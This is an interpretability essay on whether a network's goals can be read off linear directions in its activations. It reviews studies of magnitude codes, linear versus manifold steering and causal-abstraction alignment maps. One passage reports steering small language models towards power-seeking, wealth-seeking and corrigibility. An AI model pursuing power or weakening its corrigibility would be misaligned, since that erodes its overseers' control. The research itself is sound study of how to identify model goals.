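Transformers don't seem to use the overall length of an activation to represent truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for these concepts on whole activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%, where 50% is chance, and results for the other models and concepts were similar. When the researchers steered strongly towards a concept, making the steered activation 20% longer improved the model's fluency but hardly changed how strongly the concept appeared in its output.

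*Size Doesn't Matter* reports that swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed a model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since two tokens' directions can be far apart even when their lengths are similar. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) avoided this problem by rotating or rescaling activations so that both changes moved them equally far. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, rotation increased the prediction error up to 43 times as much as rescaling did.

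Rescaling did more harm to grammar, however. A larger rescaling cut the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while an equally large rotation cut it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation is only 0.14, so length accounts for about 2% of the variation in depth. The damage could instead occur because rescaling changes how far later sublayers turn the activation. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small rescalings increased the prediction error about five times as much as rotations did, so the relative importance of length and direction depends on the model.

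These results are evidence against codes that use an activation's overall length, at least for the concepts tested. They provide little evidence about size along a single direction, because rescaling an activation to length 1 preserves the relative sizes that such a code could use. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied size along single coordinates, which they call neurons. They found that a neuron's values for one topic formed a bell curve, often with limited overlap with the curves for other topics. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, one neuron had middling values for stories about science and technology. Its lower values tended to occur with traces of world news or sport, and its higher values with business.

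They then tried to erase one topic at a time by setting 30% of the neurons to zero. This reduced Llama's accuracy on the target topic by 93 points and on the other topics by 66. When they set a neuron to zero only if its value was in the target topic's range, accuracy on the target topic fell by the same amount, but accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points. Using ranges with sparse autoencoder features gave a similar advantage.

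This shows that ranges can make interventions more selective, but not that the model uses the ranges. Setting fewer values to zero should do less collateral damage anyway. A concept can also occupy a middle range on one neuron when the layer encodes it linearly. If a layer represents sport, technology and business at the corners of a triangle, technology will lie between the other two along some axes, but a single threshold along another direction can pick it out. To show that the model uses the range, an experiment would have to move an activation through it along the neuron's axis alone and change the model's behavior at each stage.

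*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind. The models read descriptions of boxes and their contents, and the researchers shifted the activation for one box along a single direction that tracked its place in the list. In the paper's example, one shift changed the model's answer for what was in Box Z from coffee to the stone, and another changed it to the map. So the position along one direction helped determine which object the model retrieved. We could also describe this direction as carrying an ordinary quantity, the place in the list, just as "how far east" is a quantity that helps identify Denver. Either way, a goal of fetching the second object of three would require a band of values along it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models combine positional information with two other ways of retrieving such objects, so the direction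 alone doesn't determine the answer.

Image models differ in how much they rely on the length of their activations. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) rescaled the activation for each image patch to length 1, then used the model's own classifier to identify the image's content from that patch alone. Average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut, which the paper interprets as a sign that MambaOut relies more on length. But length might only indicate how strongly a patch supports a class, which would be intensity in the usual sense.

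The case for magnitude codes in large models therefore rests mostly on analogy. In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list an onion representation only for the GRU. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop onions too, because large models must fit very many features into limited space, but they did not test this. They also note that an onion suits reading a sequence in order and can't serve as a general memory. None of these experiments found a goal stored in the size of an activation. The best-tested representation of an evaluation so far, the direction for task preferences in Gemma, behaved like an intensity, since steering further along it made the model more likely to choose the same task.

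If the magnitude of an activation encoded the goal, the target would change partway through such a sweep. In a transformer, though, a large push along w also shrinks everything else after normalisation. In the robot's layer, going from 2w to 6w cut the share of u from 0.83 to 0.45, although u itself was unchanged. If the robot changed course, the reason could be that a size of 6 along w encodes something different from a size of 2, or that the network had partly lost whatever u represented. To separate these explanations, one could lower the normalised u to 0.45 while holding the normalised w at 0.55. This isn't possible in a layer with only those two directions, but a real layer has others that could take up the difference. If the robot kept its course when u alone was weakened, the size along w would be the likelier cause of the change.

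## When linear goal statements go wrong and when they are good enough

The statement "the network acts to raise w·h" has no upper limit. It ranks an outcome with a projection of 1,000 above one with a projection of 10. Researchers can fit the direction w only to the activations they have collected, so applying the statement to any others is extrapolation. This is why a sum fitted to rosters that rarely had both doctors on call ranked that combination highest, and why a direction that leads from the aisle to the loading bay continues to the returns desk. A goal stated as a region, by contrast, can be fully satisfied, and going further does not satisfy it any better.

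### Where the predictions separate

Suppose a network orders food for a canteen that serves 100 people, and w·h is the number of meals an order will provide. In training, no order provided more than 80 meals, and the network always chose the larger of two orders. These choices fit both the linear goal statement, with a score of w·h, and a goal of feeding everyone, with a score of min(w·h, 100), because the two scores are identical up to 100. A researcher can't determine from the training choices which is right.

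Now a supplier offers 100 or 300 meals at the same price. Under the linear statement, the network takes 300. Under the capped one, it has no preference, and even a slight concern about waste would make it take 100. The difference grows if the network can order repeatedly. With the capped goal, it stops once it has enough, but if it acts to raise w·h, it keeps ordering as long as it has money. If surplus food also counts against an order, as surplus water did for the tank, the linear statement gets the preference backwards.

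The linear score also assigns values to activations that no outcome produces. On the weekday circle, the direction w midway between Saturday and Sunday gives both days 0.90, and no point on the circle scores above 1. The activation 10w represents no day but scores 10. This does no harm while the network chooses among real days, because 10w is never one of its options. But scores off the circle start to matter if an unfamiliar input, or one designed to fool the network, pushes the activation there. A researcher who knows only the direction also can't tell that scores for real days stop at 1.

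### Steering in a straight line

Steering experiments show how networks behave at activations that ordinary inputs don't produce. In 2026, several groups compared two ways of moving an activation from one value of a feature to another. Linear steering follows a straight line, usually by adding a growing multiple of the difference between two average activations. Manifold steering follows a curve through the activations for the values in between.

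Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution, and examined its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predictions closely matched the distribution, so the model had in effect estimated both its mean and its standard deviation (a measure of spread). With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Linear steering made the predictions much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500, whereas steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

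For comparison, an even mixture of the two original distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. A wide spread can also occur naturally. When the list itself switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions widened too, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the straight path may have passed through something like the model's ordinary uncertainty. Even so, the researchers meant to change only the model's belief about the mean, and they also changed its belief about the spread.

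They also tried to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and spread by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread, but the predictions did not match the real activations. A goal statement that adds directions for the two quantities could therefore be unreliable when both change at once.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much steered outputs differ from natural ones. They steered Llama 3.1 8B between pairs of values in four simple addition tasks, such as naming the day four days after Monday. At 50 points along each path, they measured the distance from the model's output probabilities to the nearest point on a curve fitted to its unsteered outputs. The table gives the total distance, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

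| Task | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of words unrelated to the task exceeded that of any single answer. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found bent much like the fitted curve. For weekdays, the agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for the curve and 0.42 for a straight line. This suggests that the model's later layers respond to the curve and that it isn't just a convenient summary of the data.

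The same team trained a recurrent network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. They moved the network's encoding of the car's position from near the bottom of the valley to near the top of the slope it must climb. When they moved it along the encoding's curve, the decoded frames showed the car climbing smoothly. When they moved it in a straight line, the car was blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to the end. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. These correlations are weaker evidence than the frames because the researchers calculated the "outputs" from the same activations.

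The network only predicts frames, but its encoding shows how a goal statement could go wrong. The wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other both look distinctive, and their activations are close together. If an agent used this encoding and aimed for the goal, we might say that it acts to raise its projection onto the goal's direction. The wall would then score almost as high as the goal, because the projections of two activations onto a direction can't differ by more than the distance between them. If we described the agent's goal as a position along the curve instead, the wall would be at the opposite end.

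Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, steered three language models between personas. They gave each model about 2,000 character descriptions and represented each character by the average change its description made to the model's activations over 40 questions. They moved between two characters along either a straight line or a smoothed curve through other characters. One pair was a paediatrician who avoids conflict and a trial lawyer who thrives on it. They asked the model how to respond to a colleague's public criticism. Halfway along the straight line, the model wrote that it would both appreciate the criticism and challenge it, then trailed off. Halfway along the curve, it wrote a reply that acknowledged the valid points and proposed a follow-up meeting to present the evidence.

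They measured coherence by how similar a steered model's replies were to each other over a dialogue. For the 50 pairs whose curved path deviated most from the straight one, coherence was 0.72 at both ends. Halfway along, it fell to 0.43 on the straight path and 0.66 on the curved one. For the 50 pairs with the smallest deviation, the two paths nearly coincided, and average coherence in Llama was 0.68 for the straight path and 0.70 for the curved one. Human ratings of naturalness, on a scale from 1 to 5, also differed more for pairs with a large deviation (3.18 straight, 3.91 curved) than for pairs with a small one (3.65 straight, 3.72 curved).

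A straight path can produce behaviour that matches neither endpoint nor any natural stage between them, but for some pairs it works about as well as a curved one. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing the length of the curved path by that of the straight one and using the curve when the ratio exceeds 1.2, which it does for about 60% of random pairs. Their measure of length also treats movement in unusual directions as longer, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the manifold bends.

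### Pushing harder

The straight paths so far ran between two familiar points, but *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also tested pushes that continue past the data. Its method maps an activation into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, takes a straight step there and maps the result back, which produces a curved path. The first test used artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere. When the sphere was nearly flat, linear and curved steering performed similarly. When it was strongly curved, the linear direction was accurate only near the points used to find it. Linear steering pushed points far off the sphere, and the gap between the methods widened as the push grew stronger.

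They then steered two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, towards eight behaviours. The first four rows of the table show how many percentage points steering added to the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows show how much it raised another model's rating of the trait, out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Phi, linear | Phi, curved | Llama, linear | Llama, curved |
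|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigible | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Rude | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Humorous | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Sad | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excited | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

Curved steering did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons and linear steering in five, with one tie. To explain the advantage of curved steering, Raval and colleagues examined Llama's activations for corrigibility and found clusters that called for different steering directions. But linear steering worked slightly better in that case. A single direction can evidently be a good compromise even when the best direction differs between clusters.

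A more complex geometry can also do worse than a simple one. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) treat linear steering as the shortest path when distance is measured the same way in every direction of activation space. They used a model's output probabilities to train a network that measures distance differently. The resulting paths reached the intended answer in all four of the tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Outputs along the paths were more natural than with existing methods for weekdays and months, but the new method did worse on this measure for letters and ages.

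### From control to goals

All these experiments test how well researchers can control a model's behaviour, which is different from identifying its goals. For example, consider the network whose goal is weekend deliveries. Wednesday is exactly opposite the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday, so steering in a straight line from Wednesday towards the weekend passes through the centre of the circle, which represents no day. The network might behave erratically there, but a direction and a threshold are still enough to specify which days meet its goal.

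The hospital roster is the reverse case. If a layer represents each doctor's presence along its own direction, linear steering might add or remove either doctor without side effects. But no direction in that layer ranks the rosters correctly, because the network's goal is to have exactly one doctor on call. Curvature in the manifold affects how researchers should move between values, while a goal depends on how the network ranks those values.

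The tasks were also very different from pursuing a goal. In the language tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the model's answer names the value of the feature, so the feature's geometry appears directly in the output probabilities. They note that the approach has not yet been tested on more abstract dispositions, such as refusal and sycophancy. Some of the behaviours in *Curveball Steering*, such as power-seeking, sound more like goals, but choosing an answer that favours power is not the same as pursuing it over many steps.

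Still, researchers often test a proposed goal direction by steering along it, as in the study of Gemma's task preferences, and the comparisons help interpret these tests. Strange behaviour is weak evidence against the linear goal statement if steering moves the activation outside the range that inputs produce, because the network may be malfunctioning. Successful steering supports the statement only for the range of activations it covered.

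### In defence of directions

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah argued that multidimensional features do not undermine the results of linear probing and steering. Each ray from zero has a fixed meaning, so someone interested in only one property chosen in advance can still use a direction for it.

A linear direction with a threshold works well for a goal of delivering on Tuesdays. Tuesday scores 1 along its own direction and no other day scores more than 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. Sarfati and colleagues found such directions for their model's beliefs, although the beliefs lay on a curve. They fitted one linear readout for each of nine means, and together the readouts identified the correct mean with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last.

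But "Monday or Thursday" is also a property that we can choose in advance, and no ray on a single circle represents it. If we average the two days, we get a direction along which Tuesday and Wednesday score highest. We could instead use two directions, with u pointing to Monday and v to Thursday, and score each day by the larger of u·h and v·h. Monday and Thursday then score 1, Saturday scores −0.22 and the other days score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday and Thursday. Researchers could find both directions with ordinary linear methods, but this is not a linear goal statement, because taking the larger of two projections is a nonlinear readout.

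Olah's argument doesn't remove the extrapolation error either. An activation twice as long on Tuesday's ray still represents Tuesday. A network that acted to raise its projection onto that ray would prefer whichever of two deliveries it represented more strongly as a Tuesday one, even if both would arrive on the same day. In a magnitude code, the ray would have no fixed meaning.

Choosing the property in advance is also harder for goals than for probes. A researcher who trains a probe chooses its label, but someone studying a network's goal is trying to discover which property matters. Olah himself points out that no ray on a manifold is privileged, so knowing that each ray has a direction doesn't tell us which one, if any, corresponds to the network's goal.

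Another defence is that smooth things look flat from close up. If a network gives each outcome a score U(h) that varies smoothly, then for a small change δ in the activation,

U(h + δ) ≈ U(h) + ∇U(h)·δ.

The gradient ∇U(h) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For small changes around h, the network therefore acts to raise the projection of h onto this gradient, however complicated the whole goal is. The manifold is also nearly flat at this scale. A step of length d along a tangent to a circle of radius r, starting where the tangent touches the circle, ends √(r² + d²) − r outside it. If r is 1, a step of 0.1 misses the circle by 0.005, but a step of 1 misses it by 0.41.

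This could explain why linear steering did well on the flatter spheres and between the personas whose two paths nearly coincided. But a local direction is unreliable far from where researchers measured it. For the canteen's capped score, the gradient is w below 100 meals and zero above. A researcher who measured it at 50 meals would predict the score correctly for an order of 60 but not for an order of 300. Measuring it at 150 meals would suggest that the network has no goal involving food, even though it would start ordering again if half the meals spoiled. Local flatness doesn't help with the roster, because a doctor is either on call or not, so there are no small changes.

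Sarfati and colleagues tested how far a local direction stays accurate. They trained a probe to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350, then applied it to 350 and 400, 400 and 450, and so on. Accuracy declined with distance, which they take as a sign of curvature. However, a probe with a threshold at 325 would fail to distinguish 400 from 450 even if the means lay on a straight line, since both are above the threshold. The decline is evidence of curvature only if the threshold is reset for each pair.

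Linear methods often work, which is the most practical defence of linear goal statements. In Llama, linear steering raised the rudeness score by 85.7 points, compared with 26.1 for curved steering. In the study of Gemma's task preferences, a single direction was enough to predict the model's preferences fairly well and to change its choices. A linear statement is also easy to understand and has few adjustable parts, so it is sensible to try one first.

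These successes don't rule out the extrapolation error, because they come from situations like the ones used to find the direction. A probe's average accuracy depends mostly on common cases, but a goal statement is often most useful for predicting what a network will do in a rare one. Similarly, the figures for multiple-choice behaviours in *Curveball Steering* are the largest shifts each method achieved, so they don't show what stronger steering would do.

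### Testing whether a direction is enough

Researchers can choose between a linear goal statement and a richer one by comparing the two statements' predictions. They should first decide which layer and which range of situations the statement should cover. They can then fit both statements to the same set of choices. The richer one might use a capped score or a region on a curve. Both should be final before the test begins, so that researchers can't adjust the richer one to match whatever the network does.

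New situations similar to the old ones may not separate the two statements. In the canteen, the linear and capped scores make the same prediction for every pair of orders up to 100 meals. Researchers need situations where the predictions differ, such as a choice between 120 meals and 300 at the same price. The linear statement predicts that the network will consistently take 300, and the capped one predicts no consistent preference for the larger order. Researchers can also check whether the network stops once it has enough. For goals that depend on several features, the test should include rare combinations of those features, because a linear fit can suggest that the network is indifferent when it isn't, as it did for the roster.

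The researchers also need to check the activations, because behaviour can look capped for another reason. The network might never have learned to represent more than 100 meals, in which case orders of 120 and 300 might both give w·h = 100. It would then have no preference between them even if it acted to raise w·h. The result counts against the linear statement only if the larger order produces a larger projection and the network still doesn't prefer it.

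An intervention can test this more directly. The researchers could present an order of 120 meals, replace the activation with the one an order of 300 normally produces, and see whether the network becomes more likely to accept. They should stay within the range of activations that real orders produce, and follow the curve if those activations form one. If straight and curved paths lead to the same choices throughout that range, curvature is not a reason to give up the direction. They should also try changes of the same size in random directions, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

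If the two statements predict the network's choices equally well, allowing for random variation, the linear one is preferable. The researchers should include the range they tested, as in "for orders of up to 80 meals, the network acts to raise the number of meals". That is enough for a manager who never places larger orders. But someone who plans to give the network an unlimited budget can't rely on this statement, because the network could then place orders larger than those tested.

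None of the steering studies made this comparison for a network's goal. Researchers could start with the preference experiments on Gemma. They could train a small nonlinear probe on the same activations as the linear one, find pairs of tasks for which the two probes predict different choices, and let the model choose. If the nonlinear probe predicted those choices no better than the linear one, the linear statement would be good enough for tasks of that kind. Otherwise, the pairs it predicted correctly would show where the single direction fails.

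## Why unrestricted nonlinear readouts let every goal fit

When a linear goal statement fails, researchers can try a nonlinear one, such as a capped score or a region on a curve. But the more shapes a readout can take, the less they learn from finding one that fits. Suppose a layer holds a single number h, and four situations give it the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. If a goal is the set of situations that count as success, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible goals.

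A readout with one threshold marks either the situations above the threshold or those below it. That covers 8 of the 16 sets: the empty set, all four situations, {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. A cubic readout marks the situations in which some cubic function of h is positive, and it can mark any of the 16 sets. For example, −(h − 1.5)(h − 2.5)(h − 3.5) marks {1, 3} because it is positive at 1 and 3 and negative at 2 and 4.

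If a researcher proposes {1, 3} as the network's goal and finds a cubic that fits, the fit is no evidence for the proposal, because some cubic would fit any other proposal too. The fit shows only that the four values differ. A threshold that fits is weak evidence, because thresholds can fit only half of the possible sets.

How strongly a good fit counts as evidence depends on how flexible the readout is compared with the number of situations. With 20 different values of h there are 1,048,576 possible sets, and cubics can mark only 2,320 of them, so a cubic that fits all 20 situations is fairly strong evidence. A polynomial of degree 19 could mark any of the sets. Linear readouts can be just as flexible in layers with many dimensions. Given up to 1,001 situations in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a weighted sum with a threshold can mark any subset of them, unless their activations happen to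 line up in a special way.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Even a readout that fits many situations might extract information that the network never uses. Causal abstraction addresses this by testing proposed algorithms with interventions. An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, ending in an output. An alignment map (unrelated to aligning AI with human values) translates the network's activations into those variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study reversible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Such a map rewrites a layer's activation as an equally long list of new coordinates, and the researchers assign some of those coordinates to each variable.

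In one of their tasks, the input is four items. The correct output is "yes" if the first two items are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. A natural algorithm computes whether the first two are equal (L) and whether the last two are equal (R), then outputs "yes" if L and R agree. For the items A, A, B, C, L is true and R is false, so the output is "no". For D, E, F, F, L is false and R is true, so the output is again "no". If we take L from the second input and keep R from the first, both are false and the algorithm outputs "yes".

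To run the same test on a network, the researchers give the network both inputs and translate the two resulting activations into the new coordinates. They replace the first run's coordinates for L with the second run's, translate the result back into an activation and let the network finish. The network passes if it outputs "yes", which it can't do by repeating either of its original answers, since both were "no". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If every such test succeeds, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

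Causal abstraction sets no limit on how complex the alignment map can be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if we recode a network's variables reversibly, any abstraction of the original network carries over to the recoded one. Causal abstraction alone therefore gives no reason to choose one set of coordinates over another, and any limit on the map has to come from elsewhere. Most researchers have used linear maps, relying on the linear representation hypothesis.

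### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations (injectivity).
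- In every layer, for each possible output, some activation makes the network give that output (surjectivity). No input has to produce that activation.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so its output matches the algorithm's on every input.

The researchers prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail, because some language models may be unable to output certain tokens, but the researchers cite evidence that this is rare.

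A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are only four inputs and the layer has two neurons. We choose a map that sends the activation for input 1 to (1, 1), the activation for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable and leave the second spare. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can use the first to look up the variable's value.

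We copy the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 2, which gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation the map translates it back into. We also know from the pair which input supplied the variable and which supplied everything else, so we can work out the algorithm's answer. We choose an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. Once we do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, the network passes every test.

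In the full proof, the map must never use the same activation twice, but it can't run out of suitable activations. A tiny change to an activation leaves the network's output the same, so each suitable activation has uncountably many suitable neighbours, while there are only countably many possible tests. The chosen activations can therefore also be extremely close to ones that ordinary inputs produce, so checking that the edited activations look natural would not expose the trick.

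The map in this proof runs the algorithm itself and then finds an activation that leads to the right answer. The network contributes only a distinct activation for each input and the ability to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

A reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), accepts that every network implements every algorithm if the translation is unconstrained. It compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who used simple accounts of computation to argue that physical systems implement computations trivially. Many philosophers had presumed that causal requirements would block such arguments. But the reply points out that deep reversible networks could not learn some of the maps that the theorem guarantees exist.

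### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

To find out which maps are learnable, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The first assigned individual neurons to each variable, the second could also rotate or reflect the layer's coordinates first, and the third was nonlinear, a reversible neural network. They tested these on a small network that solved the four-item task with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with L and R fell substantially in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested where the network computes L and R, as the linear results had.

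Another algorithm copied the first item and did everything else in one step. All three kinds of map scored only about 50% on it, which is no better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a map exists. A nonlinear map trained on just 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples. With the full 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55% even on its training examples, probably because it was too small to learn such a complicated function.

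The maps also worked on untrained networks. When the small network had random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% for the algorithm with L and R. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver's name comes first or second in the pair. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

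Neither result follows from the theorem, since an untrained network doesn't solve the task. In a transplant, the map can produce an activation from which the network happens to give the right answer. When researchers run the network without editing it, the map doesn't change the activations, so the network still gives wrong answers.

Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance. This suggests that training gradually arranges the relevant information in a form that simple maps can extract. The researchers are inclined to see this as support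 for the linear representation hypothesis here, but say they can't justify that formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

Their most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm they knew. If p, q and r each say whether a pair of items is equal, then "(p and q) or (q and r)" always has the same answer as "q and (p or r)", but the two formulas have different intermediate variables. They trained one network to store the first formula's variables in particular neurons of its second layer. In that layer, linear maps scored almost 100% for the first formula and about 75% for the second. In a network trained to use the second formula, linear maps scored almost 100% for that formula and about 65% for the first. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% for both formulas in both networks.

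So the researchers could identify the right algorithm with linear maps but not with nonlinear ones. However, they had trained these networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, where a linear map can easily recover it. The experiment doesn't show that linear maps would identify the algorithm of a network that had developed a nonlinear code.

### What follows for goals

The theorem is about algorithms in general, so applying it to goals is an inference. Suppose a network accepts or declines delivery slots, and in all the slots researchers have examined, those on Mondays and Thursdays were also the cheap ones. One researcher says the network aims for those two days, and another says it aims for low prices. Each claim can be written as an algorithm. One algorithm computes the day and accepts the slot if it is Monday or Thursday, and the other computes the price and accepts the slot if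 it is below some limit. Both match every choice the network has made.

Suppose also that a layer stores the day and the price along separate directions, and later layers use only the price. Copying the price from one run to another then changes the network's choice, but copying the day along its direction does not, which is evidence against the first algorithm. But if the theorem's assumptions hold for the slots examined, there is some alignment map under which copying the coordinates labeled "day" changes the choice exactly as the first algorithm predicts. Researchers who allow any map will therefore find that both goals fit perfectly, and they can't use the test to determine which one the network has.

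The theorem applies only to goals that agree on the behaviour examined. If someone offers a cheap slot on a Wednesday and the network accepts it, its choices no longer match the first algorithm, so the theorem no longer applies to that algorithm. Researchers have to check the network's unedited choices to notice the mismatch, because a powerful map could still score well on transplants, as it did in the untrained networks.

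Some rival explanations remain even when researchers use simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, the function behind the roster with exactly one doctor on call. The network was small enough for them to list all possible explanations. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that compute the function correctly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or". They then tried two algorithms chosen in advance and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

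When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the decrease stopped being significant after four functions. Large models do many things at once, so they might have fewer interpretations relative to their size.

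Many of these rivals don't matter for goals. "One or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are different algorithms, but they accept the same rosters, so a network would have the same goal whichever it used. The day and the price are a more serious case, because those goals diverge in situations the researchers have not yet examined.

### Limiting the map

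Requiring the alignment map to be linear rules out the lookup tables in the theorem's proof, but the goal statement can still be nonlinear and can describe a region on a manifold. For example, a linear map can isolate the plane of the weekday circle, and researchers can then use any function of position in that plane, including one that picks out Monday and Thursday.

But allowing only linear maps excludes some codes that networks use, such as the onion representations in the smallest recurrent networks, where interventions on linear subspaces almost never worked. If one of those networks had a goal about the second token, a linear map would probably miss it.

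*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that aren't there, because they sometimes link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In the delivery network, a direction that mixes day and price could imitate a variable for the day. It would predict the day, and moving along it would change the network's choice, but only because of the price. The paper finds that more expressive maps make such mistakes more likely. In one case, the map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends expressive maps where simple ones fail, along with harder tasks.

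A stricter version also limits the size of the weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment maps between two models are not unique, and its definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer. This prevents a readout from amplifying a tiny difference that might be noise, but it could also exclude a small signal that the network amplifies in a later layer.

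Researchers can penalize complex readouts instead of banning nonlinear ones. One way is to count the bits needed to describe the readout. With 20 situations, listing which ones count as success takes 20 bits. Picking out one of the 40 sets that a threshold on a single number can mark takes about 5 bits, and picking out one of the 2,320 sets that a cubic can mark takes about 11. Either description is shorter than the list if the set it picks out matches the successes, whereas a polynomial of degree 19 saves nothing. This approach allows a nonlinear readout if describing it takes fewer bits than listing the successes.

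However, the number of bits needed to describe a goal depends on how the network represents the relevant features. The goal of choosing prices that end in 9 takes few bits to describe if the layer arranges numbers around a circle, and many if it puts them on a line. A complexity penalty could therefore rule out this goal in one network and accept it in another that makes the same choices. Some goals may also be complicated in any representation, such as following a tax lawyer's list of acceptable deductions. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers have argued for years about how to balance the accuracy of probes against their complexity, without agreeing on a rule. Simplicity didn't settle which explanation to accept for the exclusive-or network either, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

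*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also warns that a good score doesn't rule out gerrymandered maps, which are complex enough to pass any test. It suggests three partial remedies: assigning separate parts of the network to each variable, penalizing maps that ignore causal influences, and changing several variables at once. The maps in the theorem already keep separate coordinates for each variable and pass tests that change several together, so the first and third remedies help only if researchers also limit how the map can recode the layer.

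### Testing the map on new inputs and other networks

A lookup table has no entries for new inputs, so researchers can require the map to work on them. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with completely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the model with random weights but still scored 100% on the trained model, where the linear map also did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the trained model had learned something about the order of names that applied to any name.

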